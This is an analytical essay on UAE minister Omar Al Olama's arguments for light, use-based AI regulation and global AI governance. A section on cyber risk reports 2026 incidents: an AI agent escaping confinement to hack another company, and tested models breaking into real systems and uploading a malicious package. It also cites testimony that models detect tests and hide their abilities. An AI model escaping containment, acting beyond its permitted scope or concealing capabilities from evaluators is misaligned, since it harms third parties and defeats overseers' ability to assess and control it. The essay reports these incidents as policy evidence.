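# Omar Sultan Al Olama's case for agile AI regulation and global AI governance

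## Al Olama's office and the UAE's rules on AI

Omar Sultan Al Olama has been the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for artificial intelligence since 2017, when no other country had a similar post. He argues that national AI rules should be quick, light and aimed at particular uses, and that the largest dangers need agreement among countries. The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, and Abu Dhabi and Dubai are by far the most powerful. Federal law generally covers the whole country, each emirate adds its own laws, and special business districts called free zones have further rules and exemptions. AI rules come from all these levels, and a federal minister controls only some of them.

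### Posts and powers

According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Omar Sultan Al Olama*, the minister added the digital economy and remote work to his portfolio in July 2020, and in 2023 he became director general of both the Prime Minister's Office and the office of Dubai's crown prince. He is also vice chair of the World Governments Summit, a yearly meeting of governments and companies in Dubai, and deputy managing director of the Dubai Future Foundation, a government body that promotes new technology. The summit role gives him a public platform but no legal power. The 2023 posts probably matter more for policy because they place him close to the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, who also rules Dubai and chairs the federal Cabinet.

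The largest addition came on 14 June 2026, when Sheikh Mohammed announced the AI and Data Authority, a federal body chaired by Al Olama. The official statement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, lists the three bodies the Authority absorbs: Al Olama's existing AI office, the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator, and the UAE Data Office, which was meant to enforce the privacy law. The Authority reports to the Cabinet. It may propose national policies, strategies and legislation, sets standards for managing data and AI, and checks that federal bodies comply.

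Most of that concerns the government's own use of AI. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that the UAE wants to deliver half of all government services within two years through agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, and plans to train 80,000 public workers to use it. The Authority's power over private companies is much less clear. In *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data*, the law firm Al Tamimi & Company wrote that the body's practical influence would depend on whether its formal mandate includes powers to make rules, supervise and enforce. Based on what the government has announced, Al Olama can draft a law and argue for it, but the Cabinet decides.

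That decision also depends on people other than Al Olama. In April 2026 the government renamed one of its senior committees the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs it, and it reviews policies and legislation from all federal bodies, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government*. Abu Dhabi, where much of the country's AI money is, has its own AI council, run not by Al Olama but by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. An Abu Dhabi law of January 2024 tasked that council with regulating AI projects, research, infrastructure and investment in the emirate. Two months later the council announced MGX, a technology investment company. *UAE*, a guide by the law firm Ashurst, names MGX's founding partners as Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign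 wealth fund, and G42, the state-backed AI company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. The council therefore both regulates AI in Abu Dhabi and launches investors in it.

The General Secretariat of the Cabinet, not Al Olama, runs two of the programmes that best fit his arguments. These are RegLab, the federal government's regulatory sandbox programme for new technologies, and the project to draft laws with AI. Maryam Al Hammadi, another minister of state, heads the secretariat. Al Olama's nearest formal link to RegLab is the Dubai Future Foundation, which helped launch it.

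### Agile, light-touch and sandbox

Descriptions of the UAE's approach tend to conflate three terms. Agile regulation uses rules designed to be revised often and quickly as a technology changes. Light-touch regulation places few binding duties on companies before they release a product. A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product under supervision, with temporary permission or relaxed rules.

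A country can have any one of these without the others. A voluntary code that nobody revises for ten years is light but not agile. A strict regime can run sandboxes, as the UAE's financial regulators do. In Dubai's financial free zone, a firm that wants to test a new product must first apply to the regulator and complete an authorisation process. Abu Dhabi's equivalent does not hold firms in its trial to the full set of requirements for ordinary financial companies, according to the UAE Government's *Regulatory sandboxes in the UAE*. Such an exemption is useful only because the rules outside the trial are heavy.

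Dubai's rules on driverless cars are agile but not light. The emirate's 2023 law left most of the detail to its transport authority, which can rewrite a bylaw faster than the ruler can issue a new law. The authority filled in that detail with a bylaw in November 2025. The law firm Bracewell (2026) counted 14 obligations on operators and agents in the bylaw. Vehicles must also pass tests in Dubai, under the local climate, and nobody may alter or delete their electronic records without the authority's approval.

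### The rules in late 2026

The UAE has no statute devoted to AI. What it has is a mixture of general laws, rules for particular sectors and voluntary principles.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Decree-Law 25 of 2018, on interim licences | Yes, for firms that hold a licence | The Cabinet approves licences; RegLab supervises |
| Federal Decree-Law 45 of 2021, on personal data | Yes, on paper | No clear authority over private firms as of June 2026 |
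| Data rules of the Dubai and Abu Dhabi financial free zones | Yes, inside each zone | Each zone's data protection commissioner |
| Cybercrime, penal and civil law | Yes | Prosecutors and courts |
| Dubai's Law 9 of 2023, on driverless vehicles | Yes | Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority |
| Health rules in Dubai and Abu Dhabi | Yes, for health services | Each emirate's health regulator |
| AI Ethics Guide (2022) and AI Charter (2024) | No | Nobody, as law |

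The voluntary documents cover AI in general. Latham & Watkins' *AI in the UAE* (2025) describes the charter as 12 ethical principles, including safety, human oversight and the reduction of bias, with no legal force. The sector rules are narrower and stricter. Dubai's health policy requires independent validation of medical AI and allows it to support a clinician's decision but never to replace it. A company therefore seems to face no AI-specific federal duty before releasing a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, but a company that sells a diagnostic tool or a robotaxi does face duties.

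The data protection law is the weakest of the binding rules. It came into force on 2 January 2022, but by June 2026 the government had still not issued the regulations needed to apply it, which were supposed to settle matters such as the legal grounds for using personal data and the duty to report breaches. The law gives the Data Office strong powers, and Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) lists investigations, audits and significant fines. But the office never became fully operational, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), and businesses outside the free zones could not tell who was meant to supervise them. Al Olama has now inherited this unfinished work, which is probably the best early test of whether his Authority will regulate companies at all.

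The strictest general rule on AI in the UAE applies in Dubai's financial free zone, a district built to attract foreign banks. It covers autonomous systems that process personal data. A firm that uses one must tell people so and appoint an officer responsible for it. The firm may use such a system for high-risk processing only if the zone's commissioner has set audit and certification requirements and the system meets them. Both of the country's financial free zones issue decisions and impose sanctions.

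Little seems to have changed since June. *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*, by the law firm CMS, had listed no forthcoming AI legislation, and no statute appears to have followed the Authority's creation. In October an opinion column in Al Bayan, *الإمارات تكتب قانون المستقبل* (2026) ("The Emirates writes the law of the future"), still treated AI legislation as something the country had a historic chance to build. A newspaper column is weak evidence on a point of law, but it would be odd to publish this one just after a statute had passed. However, a comprehensive revision of the civil code, the general law governing contracts and compensation for harm, was due to take effect on 1 June 2026, so older guides to AI liability in the UAE cite a text that is now out of date.

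### One product through RegLab

RegLab is based on the UAE Government's *Federal Decree Law No. (25) of 2018* (2018), which has a single operative article. It allows the Cabinet to grant an interim licence to a project that uses AI or other new technology if no legislation yet regulates it. The Cabinet may also temporarily exempt the project from any federal law, to the extent that the project requires, but not from the laws of the emirates. The stated purpose is to prepare permanent legislation.

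The UAE's *Cabinet Resolution No. (14) of 2019* requires an applicant for a RegLab licence to show that the project is feasible, study its social, economic and other effects, identify its risks and plan how to manage them, and prove expertise in the field. If RegLab approves the application, it sends the Cabinet a recommendation that includes the views of the government bodies concerned and the federal laws from which the project needs exemption. If the Cabinet agrees, RegLab issues the licence and sets its length and conditions. The firm must still obey every law from which the licence does not expressly exempt it, and it is solely liable for harm to third parties. RegLab can also demand financial or other guarantees. Applicants therefore have a fair amount of work to do before a trial begins, and each licence needs the agreement of the country's highest executive body, even though the scheme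 has a reputation for speed.

The best-documented case is the driverless taxi of WeRide, a Chinese company. The Cabinet approved its licence on 3 July 2023, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet approves testing of self-driving vehicles on its roads* (2023). *UAE pushes ahead with autonomous vehicle adoption* (Nagraj, 2023) noted that WeRide's cars had already spent more than a year on UAE roads in public tests and operations, and that Dubai had issued its own law on driverless cars that April. Because the emirates had begun this process before the federal licence, it is hard to say how much RegLab itself sped it up.

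A federal traffic law followed in September 2024, recognising self-driving vehicles for the first time but leaving the conditions for inspecting, licensing and testing them to a later Cabinet decision. WeRide began tests with nobody at the wheel in the second quarter of 2025, and by October its taxis had covered more than 800,000 kilometres in Abu Dhabi. On 13 November 2025 the emirate's transport regulator announced the first two permits for commercial driverless service, for WeRide and a rival, AutoGo-K2. AutoGo-K2 received approval for driverless service on one island about ten weeks after its first deployment. Abu Dhabi Mobility's *Abu Dhabi Becomes the First City in the Region* (2025) credits RegLab as a partner in the launch. The regulator monitors the cars live through a digital platform that logs incidents and violations.

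More than three years after the first licence, self-driving vehicles are on the road under binding emirate rules, but the permanent federal rule has not been issued. The traffic law gave the Cabinet six months from its entry into force to issue executive regulations. In August 2026, Bracewell still listed both those regulations and the decision on self-driving vehicles as pending. In November, Al Hammadi said that commercial service was under way after successful tests through RegLab and that a Cabinet decision was being prepared, according to Al Bayan's report of her speech, *مريم الحمادي* (2026).

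It is hard to know whether this case is typical. The government does not seem to publish the total number of licences it has issued. Its page on sandboxes gives five examples: an electric cargo aircraft, an electric vertical take-off aircraft, a health data project, self-driving vehicles and fractional bonds. The page gives no count of refusals, failed trials or licences that led to permanent legislation, so outsiders cannot work out a success rate.

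### Laws drafted with AI

The UAE was already changing its laws quickly before it brought in AI. Al Hammadi said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that the country had changed 90% of its laws in four years (Arab News, *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate*, 2026). The figure includes amendments of any size, so it is a better measure of legislative activity than of the laws' quality.

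The plan to use AI for this work dates from April 2025, when the government announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office to lead it. A white paper released at the Davos meeting set out the design. The design centres on a "digital twin" of the law, a live, machine-readable copy of the country's legislation, regulations and case law, including those of the free zones. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* describes how officials would use it. They could ask which laws apply to a situation or how a proposed law would interact with existing ones. The system would look for gaps and conflicts, draft new text within limits that people set, and track a law's effects against chosen measures once it was in force. Officials could then issue guidance or adjust the law.

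The white paper treats AI as an assistant to legislators and requires an authorised human to decide at every critical point between the data and the final law. The UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) quotes Al Hammadi as telling the Davos audience that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human." In her November speech, she applied the same principle to a trade licence that an AI agent processes and issues, saying that the applicant must be treated fairly, know which body is responsible, and be able to challenge a wrong or biased decision.

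The system is meant to shorten the legislative cycle by up to 70%, and the government aims to open it in 2027 to federal and local bodies, legislators and the legal specialists who will review its drafts. The 70% is still a target, since the system is not yet in general use, and it is in some tension with the white paper's principle that clear and coherent law comes before faster law. If drafts arrive three times as fast and the number of reviewers stays the same, each draft will get less attention, and human approval could become a formality. The Cabinet's secretariat developed the white paper with the consultancy PwC and with Presight, a G42 company, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). This raises a question of independence, because a firm from the country's leading AI group helped design a system that may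 one day draft the rules for its own industry.

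## The case for light domestic rules, and its critics

Al Olama has made his case for light rules piecemeal, in speeches, interviews and one signed essay over about three years. Taken as a whole, the argument is stronger than its slogans suggest. But it relies on a story about Ottoman history that is probably false, and on a view of AI's abilities that the events of 2026 have made hard to defend.

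### The argument in his own terms

Al Olama starts from the view that AI covers many different technologies. "You can't govern AI," he told a Dubai conference in October 2023, because a self-driving car needs very different rules from a language model or a computer vision system (Cabral, *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI*). The next month he told Al-Monitor (2023) that trying to regulate "everything that has the word AI in it" was a non-starter. He favors use-based regulation, in which governments regulate what people do with AI, sector by sector. One practical advantage is that a health regulator already knows what a bad diagnosis looks like, while a single AI regulator would have to learn medicine, banking and road safety.

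He also thinks most laws arrive too late. In TIME's *I Was the First AI Minister in History* (2024), he wrote that rule-making that takes years is "acutely ill-equipped" for AI, and that an act that takes effect years later is neither agile nor effective. He probably had the European Union's AI Act in mind, since negotiators had agreed on its main terms a month earlier. He wanted short, simple rules instead of thousand-page documents. But a country with few AI rules can be slow too, as the UAE's unfinished data protection law shows.

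Good rules also need officials who understand the subject. At Davos in January 2024 he complained that some of those dealing with AI were "approaching this with ignorance," according to GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*. He has since said in Frontier Enterprise's *AI as national policy* that the UAE's remedy was to send senior officials to study at Oxford and other institutions, and that every government body now has a chief AI officer. Few people would object to these measures, but officials' lack of knowledge is a weak reason to delay regulation, because they can learn about a technology while they draft rules for it.

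His most distinctive claim is that a country should adopt AI first and restrict it later. He explained this at a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 (transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation*, 2026). He recalled that a European country had banned ChatGPT in the same month that the UAE Cabinet decided to get as many people as possible to use it. The government had judged that it would do more good than harm. If harm appeared, he said, the response would be "gradual restriction rather than going from zero to 100." He added that countries of the UAE's size "can't bully large companies" and so have to work with them.

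The European country was almost certainly Italy. Its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 and let it return about four weeks later, after OpenAI had added privacy information and age checks. Because the ban was short and led to some changes, it is too mild an example to support his argument well.

Al Olama made the case most recently in an October 2026 interview with CNBC, which Al Bayan reported in Arabic. He called the UAE's position cautious optimism and said the country would never ask companies to stop progress. He also objected to AI companies calling themselves "labs", arguing that the word suggests non-profits working for the public good when these are businesses seeking revenue. He wanted the debate to move from whether the technology is dangerous to how to hold the companies accountable.

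He is right about the word, but a company can be held to account only if it has a duty and someone has the power to punish it for breaking that duty. The UAE's general AI principles provide neither. His remark in Delhi raises a further problem, since a government that cannot bully large companies may also struggle to discipline them. He told CNBC that the UAE already has proactive rules that keep the technology from getting out of control without restricting innovation, but it is hard to tell which binding rules he meant for general-purpose models.

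### The printing press

Al Olama's favourite warning against over-regulation comes from Ottoman history. Hetzner (2023), in *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*, reported the fullest version, from a conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2023. In this account, the Middle East banned the printing press for 200 years, and the region then lost its lead in learning. The ban had three causes that resemble today's worries about AI: calligraphers feared for their jobs, religious scholars feared that people would print false versions of the Quran, and the sultan's advisers, who did not know what the technology would do, preferred to ban it and watch what happened elsewhere.

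Historians have found no good evidence that Ottoman sultans banned printing. In the usual story, Sultan Bayezid II forbade it in 1485 and his son Selim I renewed the order in 1515. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, treated this as a rumour that began in early modern Europe and that nineteenth-century Ottoman writers and twentieth-century historians later adopted. In a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she concluded that the sources available today do not support a ban. In a tribute to Schwartz, the Harvard historian Blair (2023) noted that Schwartz had traced the claim to the French author André Thevet, who made it in 1584 without evidence.

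Other records also weigh against the idea of a general hostility to print. Jewish immigrants set up a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians followed in the 1560s. Leber (2025) reports in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople* that in 1588 Sultan Murad III allowed two Italian merchants to import books printed in Arabic, Ottoman and Persian, and protected their trade from interference by officials. İbrahim Müteferrika founded the first Ottoman Turkish press in the 1720s as a private venture with the authorities' support (Sabev 2019).

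The research is fairly favorable to the calligraphers and scholars. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, found that religious scholars checked the new press's books for errors and revived the press after its founder's death, and that calligraphers shaped the look of printed books. However, the religious ruling that approved the press in 1727 excluded books on Islamic law and theology. Başaran's evidence starts in the eighteenth century, so it cannot rule out earlier opposition.

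Economic historians are more willing to believe in some kind of restriction. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, accept that nobody has proved the decree authentic. But they point out that the permission of 1727 reads as though it lifts a restriction, and that before the eighteenth century the only printed books in Arabic script found in the empire were imports. They attribute the delay to the sultans' need for legitimacy. Religious scholars persuaded people to obey the ruler and pay taxes, and their influence depended on their control of teaching, which cheap books would have weakened.

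In their model, the ruler's revenue is β₀S₀θe^(γθ), where β₀ is the share of output that the ruler can collect before the new technology arrives, S₀ is that output, θ is how productively society is allowed to use the technology, and γ is the technology's effect on the ruler's legitimacy. The current technology has θ = 1, and the most productive use of the new one has θ = θ*. If γ is greater than −1/θ*, the ruler gains by allowing free use. If γ is between −1 and −1/θ*, revenue peaks at θ = −1/γ, so the ruler permits some uses and forbids others. If γ is below −1, the ruler does best to suppress the technology altogether. The sultans quickly adopted gunpowder, which made them stronger, and this is hard to reconcile with a simple fear of the unknown.

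Either a ban or weak demand could explain the absence of locally printed books. If a ban had been the main obstacle, one would expect more books once it was gone, but very little printing followed the permission of 1727. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, describes Müteferrika's press as an accident in an environment that was not ready for it, and dates the real start of printing in Turkish and Arabic to the following century.

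Part of Al Olama's argument still holds. Research described in Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* links the late spread of printing to lower levels of education and skill in lands that the Ottomans had ruled. Adopting an important technology slowly can therefore do great harm, which is a fair reason to encourage the use of AI. But the research does not show that cautious regulators caused the delay. If Coşgel and colleagues are right, the danger is a ruler who restricts whatever threatens his own authority. That is an awkward lesson for Al Olama's government, whose limits on the press AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms Chapter 7* (2024) criticises.

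A better example from Al Olama is Britain's over-regulation of early motor vehicles, which he cited in an April 2025 speech, according to Khaleej Times. In the same speech, he called himself "pro-regulation in ways that are necessary." Britain did pass such laws, including one in 1865 that required a person to walk ahead of each self-propelled vehicle.

### One model in a clinic, a bank and a cyberattack

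Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model. A clinic in Dubai uses it to help read scans, a bank uses it to assess loan applications, and a criminal group uses it to find a way into a hospital's network.

Use-based regulation works well in the clinic. If the model misses tumours in some groups of patients, the independent validation that Dubai requires may reveal it, and the regulator can stop that use without affecting anyone else. It also works well at the bank, where a financial regulator can ask for the reasons behind refusals and check whether the model treats some applicants unfairly. A single law covering all AI would probably handle both cases worse.

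The weakness is that each regulator sees only its own sector. If an update makes the model less reliable, the health and financial regulators may each discover the fault separately, and neither necessarily has power over the developer.

Sector rules do much less about the criminals. Hacking is illegal in the UAE, but prosecutors can act only after finding an offence and a suspect, who may be abroad. The decisions that mattered came earlier, when the developer trained a model capable of the attack and chose who could have it. The United States already acts at that stage. In September 2026, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that officials had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model before its release, under a voluntary framework that can give them up to 30 days' access. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had rated "critical" for cyber capability, a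 rating that describes what the model can do regardless of who uses it. At that level, the company requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

Some harms occur without a user. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a case in which an AI agent escaped its confinement and hacked another AI company. Semafor reported that OpenAI had stopped training the model. Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had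 discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

When CNBC raised recent leaks and hacks involving the labs, Al Olama replied that people greatly exaggerate the abilities and effects of AI systems, according to Al Bayan. He acknowledged risks but dismissed scenarios of outright destruction. He has a point about the scale of these incidents, since none came close to a catastrophe and human error contributed to Anthropic's. But the intrusions were real and happened at several leading companies within a few months, so his claim of exaggeration looks wrong on hacking, at least. It also proves less than he seems to think, because a government can reject predictions of doom and still require developers to show that their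 tests are secure.

The best reply on his behalf is that a small country has little say over how the leading models are trained, since most come from American and Chinese companies. It can control how its own hospitals and banks use them, and it can leave the earlier stages to the countries where the developers are based. He could add that testing a powerful model is itself a use of AI, so rules for testing would fit his principle.

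This is a good answer for a country that only imports AI, but less so for one that wants to build it, and Al Olama told the Delhi audience that the UAE has the infrastructure to do so. Once companies train or test advanced models in the UAE, nobody is better placed than the UAE to supervise them. If testing counts as a use, use-based regulation includes much of what he says governments cannot do, because the rule would apply to general-purpose models themselves.

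### Waiting for harm

Al Olama has warned against waiting to regulate AI as often as he has warned against over-regulation. In October 2023 he said that 20 years would be too long to wait for AI governance. In his TIME essay, he wrote that the world could not afford to wait for an AI catastrophe before regulating. He recalled that governments tightened nuclear safety guidance after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and standardised air traffic control language after two Boeing 747s collided at Tenerife in 1977. In October 2024 he called for proactive, not reactive, rules, according to *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns* (Alomar, 2024).

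This conflicts less with his account of how the UAE handled ChatGPT than it seems to, because he objects to late rules as well as heavy ones. In Delhi he also asked for constant assessment and for restrictions that grow slowly but continuously, so that governments never have to take extreme measures. He used social media as his example both there and in 2024. Governments ignored its problems for 15 years, and he thinks blunt restrictions are now their only option.

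Gradual restriction assumes that the first harm will be visible, limited and repairable, so that officials can learn from it. A chatbot that gives bad advice or a loan model that discriminates usually meets those conditions, though the victims may disagree. But one of the dangers Al Olama describes in his own essay, rogue AI that paralyses critical infrastructure, does not meet them.

It is reasonable to treat ordinary and catastrophic risks differently, and governments already do. They let shops sell most new products without permission but require approval before anyone builds a nuclear reactor. With AI, the same product can carry both kinds of risk. A model that a ministry adopts to draft letters may also be good at finding flaws in software. To separate the two risks, a government would need to test models for dangerous abilities before release and decide in advance which results would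 stop a launch.

Al Olama does not seem to have proposed such a test for the UAE. He has instead called for the major powers to agree on the use of AI in destructive systems, as *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms* (Christou, 2026) reported six days after the report of his CNBC interview. His domestic policy therefore covers ordinary harms, and protection from catastrophic ones depends on an agreement that other countries have yet to make.

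His refusal to slow AI development has a similar gap. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown now, so an argument against stopping progress does not answer them.

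The industry is divided. Semafor reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the statement, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued against restricting superintelligence to a few institutions. Malay Mail (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked at the Delhi summit for "smart regulation" of the real risks, including malicious use and loss of human control. He also said that regulators were struggling to keep up, which is close to Al Olama's complaint. Large companies may favour rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford, so their support is not decisive, but it weakens the idea that only people outside the industry want regulation before release.

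Some experts share Al Olama's instinct. At Davos in January 2026, panellists argued that regulators should deal with problems as they arise, not try to solve ones that do not yet exist, according to Arab News. This is sensible advice about speculative harms, but by the summer, models breaking out of tests had become a real problem.

### Do light rules help?

In Delhi, Al Olama noted that the UAE ranks first in Microsoft's AI diffusion report, which compares how widely people in different countries use AI. The ranking is good evidence that the UAE's approach has not held back adoption, but much weaker evidence that light rules caused it.

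Al Olama himself supplied two other explanations. He called the UAE one of the "haves", a country rich enough to build AI infrastructure, and he described a Cabinet that set out to get people to use the tools. By April 2025 he was calling "acceleration" the national ethos, according to Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week*. The government later planned to train public workers to use AI agents. A wealthy state that promotes AI this hard might well reach the top of the table even under stricter rules. Isolating the effect of regulation would require comparing the UAE with countries that are as rich and as keen on AI but regulate it more heavily. Even then, measuring how much people use AI would not establish whether that use is safe or does them much good.

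The AI Seal, a certification scheme in Dubai, is an example of how the state steers companies without restricting them. Al Olama told Frontier Enterprise that only companies with a seal can win government contracts, and that to get the seal they must show how their models work. The grades run from D to S. A company with a presence in the UAE would get a C, one that does research there would probably get a B, and the top grade goes to companies that are headquartered there or meet other set criteria. If two companies make similar offers, the agency must choose the one with the higher grade. The scheme gives companies an incentive to be open about their models, but the grades mostly reward investment in the UAE, so a careful foreign developer could rank below a careless local one.

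Regulatory sandboxes are the other main piece of evidence. In February 2024 Altman suggested that the UAE could become the world's sandbox for testing AI and later lead on global rules to limit it. Al Olama said that he personally wanted this and would push for it, according to the World Government Summit's *UAE Backs Sam Altman's Idea to Turn Itself Into AI Testing Ground*. Altman was courting investors in the region at the time, so he had an interest in praising its regulators.

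Economists who studied Britain's financial sandbox found that firms raised more money after joining it. That is a real benefit, but investors may simply treat admission as a sign of official approval, and the funding result does not show whether the products were safer. RegLab's public record is too thin to answer that question either. For driverless taxis, injuries per kilometre compared with human drivers on the same roads would be far better evidence of safety than the number of permits.

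Regulators could learn only a limited amount about general-purpose models from a sandbox, even one with excellent safety results. Abu Dhabi could confine a driverless taxi to one island and watch every journey, but once a company puts a model online, people can use it anywhere and for purposes no regulator has approved.

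## The case for global governance, and its critics

Al Olama accepts that national rules have limits. At Davos in January 2024, he said that countries could not regulate AI in silos, and he listed AI with climate change and pandemics as one of three great challenges facing humanity, according to GZERO Media. In his TIME essay, published the same week, he argued that AI is global and fast-moving, and that a single nation is too "bound by borders and bureaucracy" to cope with it. He said governments should agree on rules together before a disaster forces them to.

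The argument for acting together works well for dangers that cross borders, such as a cyberattack that uses a foreign model, but Dubai can deal with a biased loan model by itself. It therefore supports a narrow agreement on those dangers, whereas Al Olama wants a framework from which countries would derive laws on everything from intellectual property to the carbon footprint of computing. His comparison with climate change is also less encouraging than he may have intended, since governments have known for decades that they share that problem and still argue over who should pay.

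### What the nuclear and aviation bodies do

The two disasters that Al Olama cites, Tenerife and Chernobyl, happened in industries that already had an international body. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) was 30 years old when two jets collided at Tenerife, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was nearly 30 at the time of Chernobyl. The disasters exposed gaps in the rules, which states could fix through these bodies. Pilots and controllers now say "take-off" only when a controller gives or cancels permission for it. Five months after Chernobyl, states adopted a convention that requires them to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. AI has no equivalent body, which strengthens the case for acting early but suggests that states should focus first on creating an institution that can revise rules, and less on the initial list of laws.

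Neither body relies on broad principles. ICAO sets detailed technical standards, and a country that departs from one must tell the others. ICAO also audits how well each government supervises its own airlines. The country where a serious accident happens must investigate it to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Much of the enforcement comes from other countries, which can refuse to let an unsafe airline land.

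Al Olama's example comes from the weaker of the IAEA's two systems. The safety standards that the agency revised after Chernobyl are mostly advisory. Under the other system, inspectors try to detect states that divert nuclear material into weapons. A state declares its material, and the inspectors count, seal and film it. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", which is eight kilograms for plutonium. If a state cheats, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. The five recognised nuclear powers accept far less inspection than other states.

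Accident reporting is probably the easiest part to copy. Cambodia's minister asked for cooperation on monitoring AI incidents at the UN Global Dialogue, the yearly meeting of all member states on AI governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The UN's *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening day, also explains why inspection would be harder. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI, told delegates that there are still no technical guarantees that AI will follow human instructions, norms or laws. Tests have shown that leading models, unlike aircraft, can recognise when someone is testing them and hide what they can do. A model is also much easier to copy than plutonium is to smuggle out of a building.

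### Two patients and one treatment

In his essay, Al Olama proposes that states agree on a few "universal basic laws" for AI, as simple as the Three Laws of Robotics that the novelist Isaac Asimov published in 1942. The first law forbids a robot from harming a human or, through inaction, letting one come to harm. The second requires it to obey people unless that would break the first law, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the other two.

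Al Olama discusses only the first law, using the example of an AI that has two critically ill patients and enough resources to treat one. He writes that under this law the AI would leave the decision to a human, who would use ethical procedures and judgement.

The law does not lead to that result. If the AI chooses either patient, it allows the other to come to harm. If it waits for a doctor, both may get worse, and the law also forbids harm through inaction. Since every option breaks the law, the law gives no reason to prefer the doctor. Al Olama needs another rule, that a human decides whenever every option harms someone. The rule is sensible, but it would have to specify how long the AI should wait and what it should do if nobody answers.

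Handing over the decision also doesn't settle what the right decision is. Suppose treatment would raise A's chance of survival from 20% to 60%, and B's from 50% to 80%. Treating A saves more lives on average, with 1.1 expected survivors (0.6 + 0.5) against 1.0 (0.2 + 0.8) for treating B. But B is more likely than A to survive if treated, and some doctors would choose B for that reason. Others would treat whoever arrived first, or draw lots, so two hospitals could obey the same universal law and make opposite choices.

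The doctor would also be relying on the AI's estimates. If those are wrong for patients like A, the doctor's approval would not correct them. This problem grows with the number of decisions. The Stack, a technology news site, wrote after the Geneva meeting that the speed and scale of AI agents are turning human oversight into a form of "security theatre".

"Do no harm" is harder still to apply when the harm depends on how someone uses what a model finds. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the scientific panel with Bengio, told delegates about a model that had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, one of the world's most secure operating systems. The same discovery can help a defender fix the flaw or an attacker break in, so a model that always reported flaws would help criminals, while never reporting them would leave hospitals exposed.

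The essay does not specify who would check that AI systems obey the laws. Developers could do it themselves, and the scientific panel found that safety checks already depend largely on their goodwill. National regulators would struggle because, as Ressa pointed out, most countries cannot yet test these systems. Either way, somebody would have to write down what counts as harm, which tests a model must pass and what happens if it fails. That would bring back much of the paperwork that Al Olama wants to avoid.

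In his defence, Al Olama calls the laws "scaffolding" for detailed legislation, so he never meant them to settle hard cases alone. Constitutions are similar, although they usually come with courts to interpret them. But countries already had such principles. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a global recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and its director-general said in Geneva that a significant gap remained between ambition and implementation. Another set of principles would probably not close that gap.

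Al Olama has since put forward a more practical idea. Ibrahim (2026), in *Omar Al Olama*, reported that he said in October 2026 that AI must earn trust through risk-based oversight and accountability before it gets broader powers to make decisions. Unlike Asimov's laws, this makes permission depend on evidence, though someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### "You can't govern AI"

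Al Olama's 2023 remark, made three months before the essay, is easier to reconcile with universal laws than it sounds. He was objecting to a single set of detailed rules, whereas the essay proposes a few principles that each country would develop into separate laws. Similarly, many countries have a general law against negligence as well as specific safety rules for cars and medicines.

The conflict also arises over who must obey a principle. A principle that binds hospitals and banks fits use-based regulation, but manufacturers build Asimov's laws into every robot before anyone gives it a job. The equivalent for AI would be a duty on developers to make general-purpose models safe before release. By choosing Asimov as his example, Al Olama has accepted, perhaps without meaning to, that governments can regulate AI itself, not just its uses.

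### The Geneva speech

On the first day of the UN Global Dialogue, Al Olama said that people are called tyrants because of their decisions, and that AI can now make decisions too. He named three protections against tyranny from history. The first was the "separation of power", by which he meant access to AI for the many, not just the few. The second was decentralisation, and he cited the UAE's investments in AI infrastructure in Africa and South America as an example. The third was an "independent judiciary".

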